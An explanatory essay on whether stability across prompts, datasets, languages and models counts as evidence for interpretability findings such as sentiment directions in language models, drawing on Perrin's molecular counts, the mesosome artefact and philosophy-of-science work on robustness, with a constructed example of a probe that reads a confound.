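# Cross-context invariance as evidence for interpretability findings

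## What an interpretability finding claims, and what it means for it to hold across contexts

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks, whereas most other testing looks only at their inputs and outputs. A finding is a claim about what some internal part of a model represents or does, for example that a pattern of numbers inside a language model represents the sentiment of a text. Researchers usually test such a claim more than once, changing the prompts, the dataset or the person speaking to the model, and if the finding stays the same, they count that as evidence for it. This consistency is called cross-context invariance, where a context is any condition under which someone tests a finding.

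Suppose that a simple classifier, given only a language model's internal activations, can separate positive from negative texts in thirty datasets, including film reviews, tweets and letters of complaint. This shows that the activations contain information about sentiment in all these datasets, but it takes several more steps to show that the model uses that information in its own computation.

### Reading and changing what is inside a model

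A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token by a list of numbers, its activation, which the model's layers update one after another. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the list has 896 numbers. Most current language models are transformers, which contain attention heads and MLP blocks. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and MLP blocks transform the information at each token. Both update a token's activation by adding their output to it, and this running total is called the residual stream.

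An activation is also a point in a space, and a direction is a line in that space along which a concept may vary. In a two-dimensional example, "great" is at (3, 1) and "awful" is at (−1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (4, 0), a direction along the first axis. A new word at (2, 5) scores 2 on this direction, above the midpoint of 1, so it counts as positive regardless of what its second coordinate represents. Real studies average over many examples before subtracting. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) took these averages over versions of a template sentence about a film, changing only an adjective and a verb. They also tried four other ways of fitting the direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means parallel and 0 means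 perpendicular.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from activations. The usual linear probe learns a list of weights *w* and turns an activation *a* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*w*·*a*)). Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. If three positive texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe ranks every negative example above every positive one.

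Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. It is a second network trained to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few units, called latents, from a large set. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the latents. On "The movie was great", one latent might respond to praise and another to cinema. People name the latents afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

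A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. Tigges and colleagues described a circuit of nine attention heads in GPT-2 small for the film template. Some heads pick up sentiment at the adjective and the verb and write it to the later word "movie". Others read from the adjective, the verb and "movie" and write to the final position, where the model produces "great" or "terrible".

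Claims of this sort need an intervention, a deliberate change to activations while the model runs. Ablation removes something, such as the part of every activation that lies along the sentiment direction. Patching swaps in a value from another input, so that a model reading "This movie was great" continues with an activation from "This movie was terrible". Steering adds a direction to the activations. Tigges and colleagues added increasingly negative multiples of their sentiment direction while a model continued a glowing review, and the continuations gradually became more negative.

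Faithfulness is how closely a proposed explanation or circuit reproduces what the full model does. One common measure uses two inputs on which the model behaves differently. Suppose the model's score for "great" minus its score for "terrible" is 4 on one review and −4 on another. If patching a circuit's activations from the first run into the second raises the difference from −4 to 2, the circuit has recovered 6 of the 8 units, or 75%. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that circuits usually explain 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

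### Decodable, used, computed in this way

The weakest claim about sentiment is that a probe can decode it from the model's activations. A stronger claim is that the model uses sentiment, so that its output depends on it. The strongest claim is that the model computes its output in a particular way, with sentiment entering at specified points and passing through specified steps.

The first two can diverge in practice, though it is hard to measure by how much. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) trained sentiment probes on scores along eight emotion directions in two Qwen models. On tweets, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.96. Removing the whole emotion subspace lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by more than nine points, compared with less than one point for a random subspace of the same dimension. But removing the emotion subspace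 also changed the activations far more. When Khan and colleagues scaled that change down to match the size of the random one, it lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points more than random removal in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger. On film reviews the difference was under 0.7 points, and no effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Matching reduces how much of the emotion component the ablation removes. Based on the average disturbances for tweets, the matched ablation removes roughly two fifths of the component in the smaller model and one fifth in the larger, so the matched figures don't prove that the models barely use sentiment. The experiment does show that an AUROC of 0.96 did not predict how much the answers would depend on the direction, or for which texts.

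Other studies have found the dependence hard to detect at all. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) found that the judged empathy of Llama and Qwen output was about the same after removing decodable empathy directions as after removing random ones, although two of those tests used samples of 15 and could have missed effects smaller than about a point. A Gemma model did show an effect for one direction. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) is more relevant to the thirty datasets because its probe transfers. The probe was trained on stories about real things to tell which way a causal relation runs, and it scored 0.844 to 0.913 on a different dataset full of nonsense words. The models' yes-or-no answers still did not reflect the information the probe could read.

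Even an ablation can end up testing only the weaker claim that a property is decodable from a model's activations, rather than that the model uses it. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) reports that deleting an axis from pleasant to unpleasant in three language models lowers the accuracy of a separate sentiment classifier trained on the models' activations. Deleting random directions of equal size lowers it by at most 0.88 points. This is good evidence about where sentiment is decodable, but it doesn't show whether the models' own answers need the axis. The paper also warns that its "causal" result is about a direction, not a circuit.

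The third claim needs more evidence than a large effect. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, using an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the bird's singing recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect did not reliably show what the region itself contributed. Language models partly recover in a similar way when researchers ablate attention heads, because later components compensate for some of the loss.

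### Which evidence answers which question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level does not by itself settle a question on the next. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply these levels to model internals, using refusal of harmful requests as their example. Sentiment would also work as an example.

Association is the lowest level. It means that the activations *h* at some layer predict the model's verdict *y* on a review, so that p(*y* | *h*) differs from p(*y*). A good predictor shows that the verdict can be decoded from that layer, but something else encoded in an earlier layer could cause both the activations and the verdict. A sentiment probe often shows even less about the model's verdict, because its training labels are human judgements of the text, which may differ from the model's answers.

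At the level of intervention, a finding describes what happens to the model's verdict when someone sets the activations to a chosen value, written p(*y* | do(*h* := *h*′)). Ablation, patching and steering all produce findings of this kind. Tigges and colleagues took film reviews that a Pythia model classified correctly and removed the sentiment direction from every token at every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, where 50% is chance, while removing random directions instead changed it by less than one point. This is solid evidence that this model uses the direction to classify those reviews, but it does not show that the direction is the only route by which sentiment reaches the answer.

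A counterfactual question concerns a single case, such as whether a model that classified a particular review as negative would have classified it as positive if one activation had been different. Joshi and colleagues regard most counterfactual claims as unverifiable at present, even though anyone can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed, because the answer depends on what stays fixed during the change. Tigges and colleagues faced this problem when they patched the commas where a model seemed to store a summary of the preceding phrase. They froze the attention patterns first, since otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas. With attention frozen, the commas mattered about as much as the phrases before them. Letting attention change would have tested a different counterfactual, and the result might have been different.

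A claim that information can be decoded from a model needs associational evidence, while a claim that the model uses that information needs an intervention. A claim that the model computes its output in a particular way usually needs several interventions, along with assumptions about what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues audited the field's claims and found that published wording is often stronger than the evidence supports.

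### What can vary

Invariance is always invariance under some change, and the changes that researchers make are of quite different kinds.

| What changes | Example for sentiment | What a stable result speaks against |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Several phrasings of the request to classify a text | The finding belongs to one template |
| Dataset | Film reviews, then tweets | It belongs to one topic or one way of labelling |
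| Language | English, then French | It follows particular English words |
| Social context (who speaks, the model's role, what the other party believes or expects) | The same complaint to a friend and to a specialist | It follows tone or the expected reader |
| Random seed | An SAE or a network trained again from another starting point | It is an accident of initialisation |
| Model | Qwen, then Llama | It is peculiar to one architecture or training run |

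Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a finding would pass the others, because each test can rule out only some rival explanations. Paraphrasing a film review changes its words but not its topic or intended reader. Retraining a network on the same corpus from another seed exposes it to the same regularities, including the misleading ones.

The sentiment direction shows how uneven results can be across contexts. Tigges and colleagues fitted theirs on toy sentences. In a Pythia model, patching the best version from one input to another reversed the prediction on every toy prompt, but only 53.5% of the time on phrases from real film reviews. For a version fitted by simple clustering, the rate fell from 72.7% to 14.8%. To test the direction in another language, they coloured each word in the opening of a French Harry Potter book by its score, which they rightly called qualitative evidence.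 They also wondered whether they had found a universal sentiment direction or only the main component of several task-specific ones.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes that doubt more precise. The study used positive and negative versions of 221 events, written in four tones and for four kinds of reader, and subtracted the activations within each pair. Averaged over new events, the differences were almost parallel to the direction found from the events used for fitting, with median cosines of 0.953 to 0.975 across three model families. For a single pair, though, that direction accounted for only 17 to 30% of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. The average direction is therefore stable across these contexts, but most of the difference between a particular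 positive text and its negative version lies in other directions.

Whether a finding replicates can also depend on the level at which it is described. Hu and colleagues note that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model size while the heads that implement it change. Similarly, the individual latents of SAEs can differ from seed to seed while the subspaces they span recur. A report that a finding replicated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level of description.

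The stability of an effect is also distinct from its size. Barez and colleagues propose scoring stability across paraphrases as 1 minus the ratio of the variance of an intervention's effects to their mean square. Effects of 0.9 and 0.1 on two paraphrases of a sentence score 0.61, while effects of 0.01 on both score 1, the maximum, even though the intervention does almost nothing.

### Two ways for the inference to fail

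Spurious invariance is invariance that owes nothing to the computation claimed, and it can arise from the contexts or from the method.

The contexts may share a confound, meaning something other than the claimed concept that varies with it in all of them. Du and colleagues built their paired texts because positive and negative examples in natural writing tend to differ in topic, wording and audience too. Let *S* be the sentiment of a text and *T* some feature of its topic, and suppose that *S* = *T* in every text of every dataset. A probe that reads α*S* + (1 − α)*T* then gives the same scores whether it reads only sentiment (α = 1), only topic (α = 0) or a mix of the two. The scores therefore cannot determine α, which statisticians call not identifiable, and testing on thirty such datasets instead of one does not help.

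The other possibility is that the method would have returned the same finding for any network. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match even a randomly initialised network to a causal model of the researcher's choosing. Simple probes are less flexible, but they can also score above chance without a meaningful direction. When Khan and colleagues replaced their emotion directions with random ones in the same models, sentiment probes on tweets still had an AUROC of about 0.75. That comparison tests whether the choice of direction matters, but not whether the network's training does. To test the training, researchers run the method on a null model, a system that certainly lacks the claimed computation, such as a network with random weights. Adding more datasets can't replace this test, which in turn can't separate sentiment from topic.

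## Avogadro's number and the mesosome: agreement that was right and agreement that was wrong

Scientists relied on agreement across contexts long before neural networks existed, with mixed results. In 1909 the French physicist Jean Perrin compared more than a dozen estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of matter. The estimates came from very different phenomena but were roughly equal, and he correctly concluded that molecules exist. From around 1960, microbiologists kept seeing the same small structure, the mesosome, in bacteria prepared for the electron microscope in various ways, and they wrongly concluded that living bacteria contain mesosomes.

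### Perrin's count of molecules

Avogadro's number, *N*, is the number of molecules in a mole, and its modern value is 6.022 × 10²³. Chemists can weigh out a mole of a substance (about 18 grams for water) without knowing how many molecules it contains. At the start of the twentieth century, some physicists and chemists still regarded molecules as a convenient fiction.

Perrin's own evidence came from Brownian motion, the endless jittering of microscopic grains in a liquid. In *Mouvement brownien et réalité moléculaire* (1909), he credits Louis-Georges Gouy with ruling out the obvious explanations in the 1880s. Gouy found the same motion at night in a country cellar as by day near a busy street, so passing traffic was not the cause. Evening out the temperature or cutting the light by a factor of a thousand made no appreciable difference. The remaining explanation was that the liquid's molecules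 strike each grain unevenly from all sides.

If so, the grains should behave like very large gas molecules. The air gets thinner with height because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out, and heavier molecules thin out faster. Perrin made emulsions of equal spheres of gamboge, a plant resin, and counted the grains at different heights under a microscope. If there are *n*₀ grains at one level and *n* at a height *h* above it, then

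*N* = *RT* ln(*n*₀/*n*) / [*φ*(*Δ* − *δ*)*gh*],

where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, *φ* the volume of a grain, *Δ* and *δ* the densities of grain and liquid, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Everything on the right is measurable. Suppose that grains with a radius of 0.212 micrometres, denser than water by 0.207 grams per cubic centimetre, become half as common with every 30 micrometres of height at 20 °C. The numerator is then about 1,690 joules per mole and the denominator 2.43 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so *N* is about 6.9 × 10²³. Perrin's best measurement gave 7.05 × 10²³.

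He also tracked how far the grains wandered. Albert Einstein had calculated that the mean squared displacement along one axis in a time *t* is *RTt*/(3π*ζaN*), where *ζ* is the liquid's viscosity and *a* the grain's radius. Using this formula and his measurements, he got 7.15 × 10²³ for *N*.

Other estimates came from phenomena unrelated to grains in a liquid, including radioactive decay. Radium emits alpha particles, which are charged helium atoms, and Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger had counted 3.4 × 10¹⁰ of them per second from a gram of radium. With its decay products present, the gram emits four times as many, or 1.17 × 10¹⁶ a day. James Dewar had found that it then produces 0.37 cubic millimetres of helium a day. At that ratio, 22.4 litres of helium, the volume of a mole of gas, contains 7.1 × 10²³ atoms.

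Perrin's table included these values:

| Phenomenon | *N*, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity and compressibility of gases | 6 |
| Thinning of grains with height | 7.05 |
| Displacement of grains | 7.15 |
| Rotation of grains | 6.5 |
| Diffusion of dissolved substances | 4 to 9 |
| Brightness of the blue sky | 3 to 15 |
| Charge of droplets condensed on ions | 6 to 9 |
| Charge carried by alpha particles | 6.2 |
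| Decay rate of radium | 7.05 |
| Helium produced by radium | 7.1 |
| Infrared radiation from hot bodies | 6 to 8 |

Perrin thought this agreement would make it hard to argue reasonably against molecules. If molecules exist, all the formulas contain the same *N*, so their results should agree. If molecules don't exist, the formulas only combine unrelated measurements, and there is no reason to expect similar results.

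A rough calculation shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that if molecules did not exist, each recipe could give any value across ten orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely. The chance that one result falls within 20% of a given value is then about 1 in 57, and the chance that five results all do so is about 1 in 600 million. The width of that range is arbitrary, but the more important assumption is that the five results are independent, so that their chances can be multiplied. If a common error affected all five, they would count as little more than one result.

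Perrin also pointed out that all the observable facts can be stated without mentioning molecules. Setting two formulas for *N* equal eliminates *N* and leaves a relation between measurable quantities, such as how an emulsion thins with height and how strongly a hot body radiates in the infrared. A sceptic could accept every such relation and still deny that molecules exist, but could not then explain why the relations hold.

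### How independent Perrin's methods were

Perrin claimed that the results could not have influenced one another, even unconsciously. His example was the helium value, which a physicist named Moulin calculated only after Perrin had published. Moulin's number therefore did not influence Perrin's, but Moulin could have known what answer to expect. He had little room to steer the result, though, because he was combining other people's published measurements.

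Shared assumptions were a more serious problem. Several methods, including Einstein's displacement formula and the measurements of charged droplets, relied on Stokes's law, which says that a sphere of radius *a* moving slowly at speed *v* through a fluid of viscosity *ζ* meets a resistance of 6π*ζav*. If the law failed for microscopic spheres, the values from all these methods would be wrong together. Critics raised this with Perrin, and according to the Einstein Papers' *Brownian Motion*, he then checked the law for his own particles, which he could do because he had other ways of measuring their radius.

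The three radium estimates in the table also share an input. Each is proportional to the number of alpha particles counted, so a count 10% too high would make all three 10% too high. The count was fairly secure, because Rutherford had counted both flashes on a screen and electrical pulses, and the two results agreed to within 1 or 2%. The emulsion estimates depend on Stokes's law but not on the alpha count, and the radium estimates don't depend on Stokes's law, so neither a failure of the law nor a bad count could have produced the agreement across the whole table.

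The closest matches in the table were partly luck. Two of the radium values came within 1% of Perrin's preferred value of 7.05, but both used inputs that later changed. The decay calculation assumed that radium has a half-life of 2,000 years. The modern figure of about 1,600 years would have lowered the result from 7.05 to 5.6. A better measurement of the helium, about 0.43 cubic millimetres a day, lowered the other value from 7.1 to 6.2. Perrin's preferred value was itself about 17% too high. The agreement was excellent evidence for the existence of molecules and the approximate size of Avogadro's number, but poor evidence for the number's second digit.

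Einstein's early estimate of *N* did not fit the others. He had calculated it in his doctoral dissertation from the viscosity and diffusion of sugar solutions. The Einstein Papers' *Dissertation on Molecular Dimensions* describes how Jacques Bancelin tested Einstein's viscosity formula in Perrin's laboratory in 1910. The experiments disagreed with the formula, and Einstein's collaborator Ludwig Hopf then found a mistake in the derivation. Correcting it gave 6.56 × 10²³. The correction was legitimate because the error was real and there was experimental evidence of it. However, nobody had a comparable reason to distrust a half-life that gave exactly 7.05, and scientists who search for mistakes mainly when a number looks wrong will end up with more agreement than their methods justify.

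### The mesosome

Mesosomes looked like bag-shaped folds of membrane inside bacteria, especially Gram-positive species, which have thick cell walls. Biologists proposed functions for them, such as dividing the genetic material between daughter cells. On this account, each copy of the chromosome was attached to its own mesosome, and the mesosomes moved apart as the cell grew.

A conventional electron microscope holds its specimen in a vacuum, so microscopists could not look at living bacteria. They usually fixed the cells with chemicals such as osmium tetroxide or glutaraldehyde, replaced the water with a solvent, embedded the cells in resin and cut thin slices. Mesosomes appeared with different fixatives and stains, and also in freeze-fracture, in which microscopists freeze the cells, crack them open and make a metal replica of the exposed surface. Freezing can replace chemical fixation,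 so this looked like independent confirmation. But microscopists often added glycerol first to prevent ice crystals, and sometimes they chemically fixed the cells before freezing them.

These preparations had no single reagent in common, but in most of them some treatment disturbed the cell while its membranes could still move, so the membranes had time to fold. Researchers had to vary the preparation to discover this. The number and size of the mesosomes depended on the fixation, and bacteria frozen very quickly, without fixatives or glycerol, had few or none. The micrographs showed real folds of membrane, but the preparation had produced them. In 1981 Ebersold, Cordier and Lüthy called mesosomes "method dependent artifacts" in the title of their paper.

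In 1993 the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used this episode against the idea that agreement between techniques can separate real structures from artefacts. He argued in "Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes" that for about 15 years microscopists had interpreted images from a variety of techniques as support for a structure that did not exist. Sylvia Culp replied the following year in "Defending Robustness" that the evidence had to be sorted by what each technique presupposed. She argued that the more robust body of evidence was then against mesosomes, since they were absent across several techniques that avoided the suspect treatments.

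Robert Hudson disagreed with Culp about how the microbiologists had reasoned. In *Mesosomes* (1999), he examined the experiments and found what he called reliable process reasoning. The researchers first asked which procedure was reliable for the purpose and then accepted its results, without needing several procedures to give the same result.

Hudson's account explains why a modest number of quickly frozen specimens could outweigh many fixed ones, but not how anyone knew that quick freezing was more reliable. Part of the answer is that quick freezing stops movement in the cell sooner, which microscopists had reason to believe regardless of their views on mesosomes. Culp's defence works as a judgement on the complete record, but it would have helped much less in 1965, when nobody had yet identified fixation as the respect in which the techniques needed to differ. Rasmussen is therefore right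 that the apparent variety of the techniques misled people, but this doesn't show that agreement is worthless when techniques really differ in the way that matters.

### Partial independence and illusory robustness

The word "robustness" in this debate comes largely from the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt. He calls something robust if it stays the same across several ways of detecting, measuring or deriving it that are at least partly independent (*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, 1981; reprinted in Soler, Trizio and colleagues, *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, 2012). A researcher who finds such agreement should also determine the range of conditions over which it holds and explain any cases in which it breaks down.

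Wimsatt uses a comparison from engineering to explain the value of independence. If each step in a chain of reasoning has probability *p* of being wrong, a chain of *m* steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*. If *m* independent routes lead to the same conclusion, and each has probability *p* of failing, they all fail with probability *p*^*m*. With *p* = 0.1 and *m* = 3, the chain fails 27% of the time, while all three routes fail together only 0.1% of the time.

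Now suppose the routes also share an assumption that is false with probability *c*, and they all fail if it is false. The probability of total failure becomes *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*^*m*. With *c* = 0.05, three routes all fail 5.1% of the time, and a hundred routes still all fail 5% of the time. Adding routes cannot reduce the risk below *c*. When people wrongly treat such routes as independent, Wimsatt calls the result illusory robustness, and he warns that even the best investigators can miss it for a long time.

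His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups as well as on individuals. In 1978 Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models of it. Almost all of them implied that group selection would matter only in rare circumstances, yet in Wade's experiments with flour beetles it was strong enough to overwhelm individual selection acting in the opposite direction. Wade then re-examined the models and found five common assumptions. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Each assumption was biologically unrealistic and made group selection look weaker. One, for example, was that groups could differ in how long they survived but not in how many new groups they produced.

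The biologists who built these models did not all want the same answer, and some were sympathetic to group selection. Wimsatt's explanation is that they shared habits of simplification, particularly treating a group as a mere collection of individuals.

Later work has undermined one of Wimsatt's positive examples. He cites Martha McClintock's study of 135 women in college dormitories, whose menstrual cycles seemed to synchronise within 17 groups. The same groups appeared when researchers asked who spent time with whom, so Wimsatt considered them detectable in two ways. In 2006 Zhengwei Yang and Jeffrey Schank reported no synchrony among 186 women living in dormitories, and argued that the synchrony in McClintock's data was no greater than chance would produce. Cycles of varying length drift into and out of step even when they don't influence each other. Nobody had therefore properly compared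 the apparent match between biology and friendship with what unrelated cycles would show.

### Whether agreement between models is evidence at all

Mathematical models, such as the group-selection models, can agree without anyone observing anything. Perrin did not face this problem because each of his methods was a measurement that added new observations.

In 1966, the ecologist Richard Levins recommended looking for this kind of agreement, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The "lies" are the false simplifications that every model in population biology contains. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that simplify differently but share a biological assumption. If they all give a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on the details of any one simplification.

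Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement among models is not itself evidence that their shared result is true. If one of the models is known to be true, its consequences are true and the other models add nothing. If all the models are false, a result they share can also be false. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, the agreement may reflect only what the models have in common.

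Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni replied in 2010 that modellers make many false assumptions only to keep the mathematics manageable. They argued that when models with different assumptions of this kind give the same result, any one of those assumptions is less likely to be responsible for it. This increases confidence that the result comes from the core assumptions the models share, for which there may be separate evidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, argues that this reply fails because it requires a kind of probabilistic independence that the models' results cannot have.

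A more modest reply, close to one Michael Weisberg gave in 2006, survives Harris's criticism. Agreement between models can show that a result follows from the core assumption under a range of simplifications, which helps us understand what the result depends on. But finding out whether the core assumption is true of any real population takes observations, such as those of Wade's beetles.

Independence between measurements is also hard to define in probability theory. In *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, Schupbach argues that the usual definitions miss the kind of diversity that matters. He outlines an alternative based on eliminating rival hypotheses, in which a new test is valuable if it can rule out an explanation of the earlier results that the earlier tests left open. Working in a cellar let Gouy rule out traffic as the cause of the grains' motion, whereas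 watching them beside a second busy street would have added almost nothing. Similarly, quick freezing could rule out chemical fixation as the source of mesosomes, which switching to another chemical fixative could not do.

### Measures that should come apart

Agreement is also weak evidence if a method gives the same answer to every question. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske addressed this problem for psychological tests by asking researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. Different measures of the same trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity).

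Suppose that psychologists measure sociability and honesty, each with a questionnaire and with ratings by acquaintances. Two sets of correlations might look like this:

| Comparison | Bad result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Different traits, different methods | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Different traits, same method | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The top row is the same in both columns, so someone who checked only whether the two measures of sociability agree would see no difference between the results. In the bad result, the questionnaire's score for sociability predicts the acquaintances' rating of honesty just as well as their rating of sociability. Both methods may be measuring a generally favourable impression. The 0.8 is evidence that the method itself also affects the scores, perhaps because some people tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

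The test depends on knowing that the traits are different. If sociable people were in fact more honest, a high correlation between the two traits would be correct. To apply Campbell and Fiske's requirement, a researcher therefore needs a theory about which things should vary separately, and a researcher with the wrong theory can reject a good measure.

Perrin's results pass a test of this kind. Larger grains moved less and thinned out faster with height, as the formulas required, so his procedure was clearly sensitive to differences between emulsions. Yet the calculated value of *N* stayed roughly constant. The number of mesosomes, however, varied strongly with the fixation. If they had been organs of the living cell, their number should have followed the cell's growth and division instead.

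### Which changes count

In *Invariances* (2001), Robert Nozick held that a fact is objective if it is invariant under all admissible transformations. The choice of which transformations to admit is therefore central to his account. He thought this invariance explained why objective facts are accessible from different angles and why different observers can agree about them.

His model was the theory of relativity. Suppose one observer measures two events as 5 seconds and 3 light-seconds apart. A second observer, moving at 0.6 times the speed of light towards the later event, measures them as 4 seconds apart and in the same place. The observers disagree about both time and distance, but the square of the time minus the square of the distance is 16 for both (25 − 9 and 16 − 0). This quantity, the squared spacetime interval, is the same for all observers in uniform motion. The physics of Galileo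 and Newton uses a different rule to convert one observer's measurements into another's. Under that rule, the second observer would still measure 5 seconds between the events, so time would be invariant instead of the interval.

Which quantity is objective therefore depends on which transformations are admissible, and Nozick did not think philosophers could settle this in advance. Scientists discover the admissible transformations as they develop their theories, and may revise the list as they learn more. This worked well in relativity because experiments favoured one rule over the other.

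The mesosome shows how the same freedom can lead to error. Mesosomes still appeared when microscopists switched fixatives, but not when they skipped fixation. A microscopist convinced that mesosomes were real could have dismissed every frozen specimen without them as a poor preparation, which would have guaranteed the invariance. To avoid this circular reasoning, scientists need reasons for accepting a transformation that don't depend on whether the finding survives it. Quick freezing met this condition, because its effect on movement in the cell doesn't depend on whether mesosomes exist.

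In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that a relation between *X* and *Y* is causal only if it continues to hold under at least some interventions on *X*. An intervention is a change to *X* that can affect *Y* only through *X*. He distinguishes this requirement from a relation's stability when background conditions change.

Stability across contexts alone can support a prediction without showing what causes what. A falling barometer reading predicts storms in many towns and in every season, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, because low air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. A relation can also be causal without being stable. Flipping a light switch turns on the lamp, but only while the wiring is intact and the power is on. Some statistical methods, such as invariant causal prediction, try to infer causes from stability with further assumptions.

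Both historical cases involved interventions as well as agreement. Gouy changed the suspected causes of Brownian motion, and the motion continued. Perrin chose the size and material of his grains and checked whether they behaved as the molecular theory predicted. Microscopists changed the fixation, and the mesosomes appeared or disappeared. They learned from this what produced the mesosomes, which they had not learned in 15 years of finding them in different species and with different stains.

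### Agreement between communities

Scientists are also reassured when inquirers with different training and interests reach the same conclusion, because it then seems less likely to be one group's prejudice. This is invariance under a change of inquirer, and the independence requirement applies here too.

Helen Longino argues in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that objectivity belongs to communities more than to individuals. Evidence supports a hypothesis only given background assumptions, and people rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares. People with different assumptions can expose them if the community has public places for criticism, responds to that criticism, shares some standards and doesn't reserve authority for a few. On this account, agreement has little value unless it has survived such criticism, because otherwise it might only mean that nobody in a position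 to object was there.

Michela Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) focuses more on what different scientific perspectives can achieve together. Each perspective has its own instruments, models and ways of judging whether a claim is reliable. When perspectives intersect, people working in one can assess claims made in another, and there is more reason to think a phenomenon is real if they can identify it from several sets of data. Massimi does not require the perspectives to be isolated from each other, and it is hard to see how they could be, since people with nothing in common can't check each other's work.

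Communities need enough contact to criticise one another, but contact also spreads mistakes and expectations. Emiliano Trizio's case study from cell biology, in the collection edited by Soler and colleagues, shows one way this happens. Reviewers often hold back a paper until its authors obtain a second result that supports the first. The demand is sensible, but it makes published agreement partly a product of selection, because authors whose second method disagreed may never publish.

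A practical test is whether a mistake in one community would be likely to occur in another for the same reason. Differences in nationality, institution or opinion don't settle this. The modellers of group selection, for example, hoped for different conclusions but still made the same simplifications. The people whose results Perrin collected worked on emulsions, radioactivity and the radiation of hot bodies, with different instruments and largely different theories, so a faulty technique in one field was unlikely to affect the others. Laboratories in several countries reported mesosomes, but many used the same fixation procedure, which Antoinette Ryter and Eduard Kellenberger had published in 1958. For deciding whether fixation creates mesosomes, their results were therefore closer to one independent result than to many.

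## A constructed example: a probe that reads the wrong thing in every context

In an invented case, we can know in advance what a probe reads. Let *c* be the concept, which is whether a review is positive (1) or negative (0). Let *k* be something else about the same text, such as whether it contains an exclamation mark (1) or not (0). In each context, *k* equals *c* with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.95, then 95% of the positive reviews contain an exclamation mark and 95% of the negative ones don't.

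Suppose one probe reads only *k*. It is right exactly when *k* equals *c*, so its accuracy is *q*. Another probe reads sentiment itself but makes random mistakes on 5% of texts.

### Twenty contexts that favour neither hypothesis

A researcher has one of these probes but doesn't know which, and she tests it on 100 texts in each of twenty contexts. If *q* is 0.95 in every context, both hypotheses predict an accuracy of about 0.95 in each, and any particular number of correct answers out of 2,000 is equally probable under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so if she thought the hypotheses equally likely before the test, she should still think so afterwards.

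One context with *q* = 0.05 is enough to tell the two probes apart. In letters to a complaints department, for example, angry customers might use exclamation marks while satisfied ones write calmly. The probe that reads *k* would score 0.05 there, and the probe that reads *c* would score 0.95. Each correct answer is 19 times as probable if the probe reads sentiment, so three correct answers in a row favour that hypothesis by 6,859 to 1. A context in which exclamation marks are unrelated to sentiment (*q* = 0.5) would also work, but it would take more examples because each correct answer is only 1.9 times as probable.

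The researcher can also use the reversed context to measure how much a probe relies on *k* and how much on sentiment. If the probe uses *k* on a share *w* of texts and sentiment on the rest, its accuracy in this context is 0.95 − 0.9*w*, so an accuracy of 0.77 would mean that *w* is 0.2.

The ordinary contexts contain more information than their accuracies show. *k* and *c* differ in about 100 of the 2,000 texts. The probe that reads *k* gets all of these wrong, while the probe that reads sentiment gets about 95 of them right. A researcher who suspects that the probe reads exclamation marks can therefore find out without collecting new data. The twenty contexts are uninformative only to someone who hasn't thought of *k* or has no record of it, as is usual when a confound is unknown.

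Small differences between contexts can also help. If *q* is 0.90 in one dataset and 0.99 in another, the accuracy of the probe that reads *k* will differ by nine points. But a researcher could easily attribute this to one dataset being harder, and sometimes they would be right.

### The chance of meeting an exception

Suppose the link between *k* and *c* breaks in a share *r* of the contexts a researcher could choose. If she draws *n* contexts at random, the probability that she misses every exception is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With twenty contexts, this is 0.67 for *r* = 0.02 and 0.12 for *r* = 0.10. If she initially thought it 50% likely that the probe reads *k*, twenty clean results would lower that probability to 40% in the first case and 11% in the second. To have a 95% chance of finding an exception, she would need 149 contexts if *r* is 0.02, or 29 if it is 0.10.

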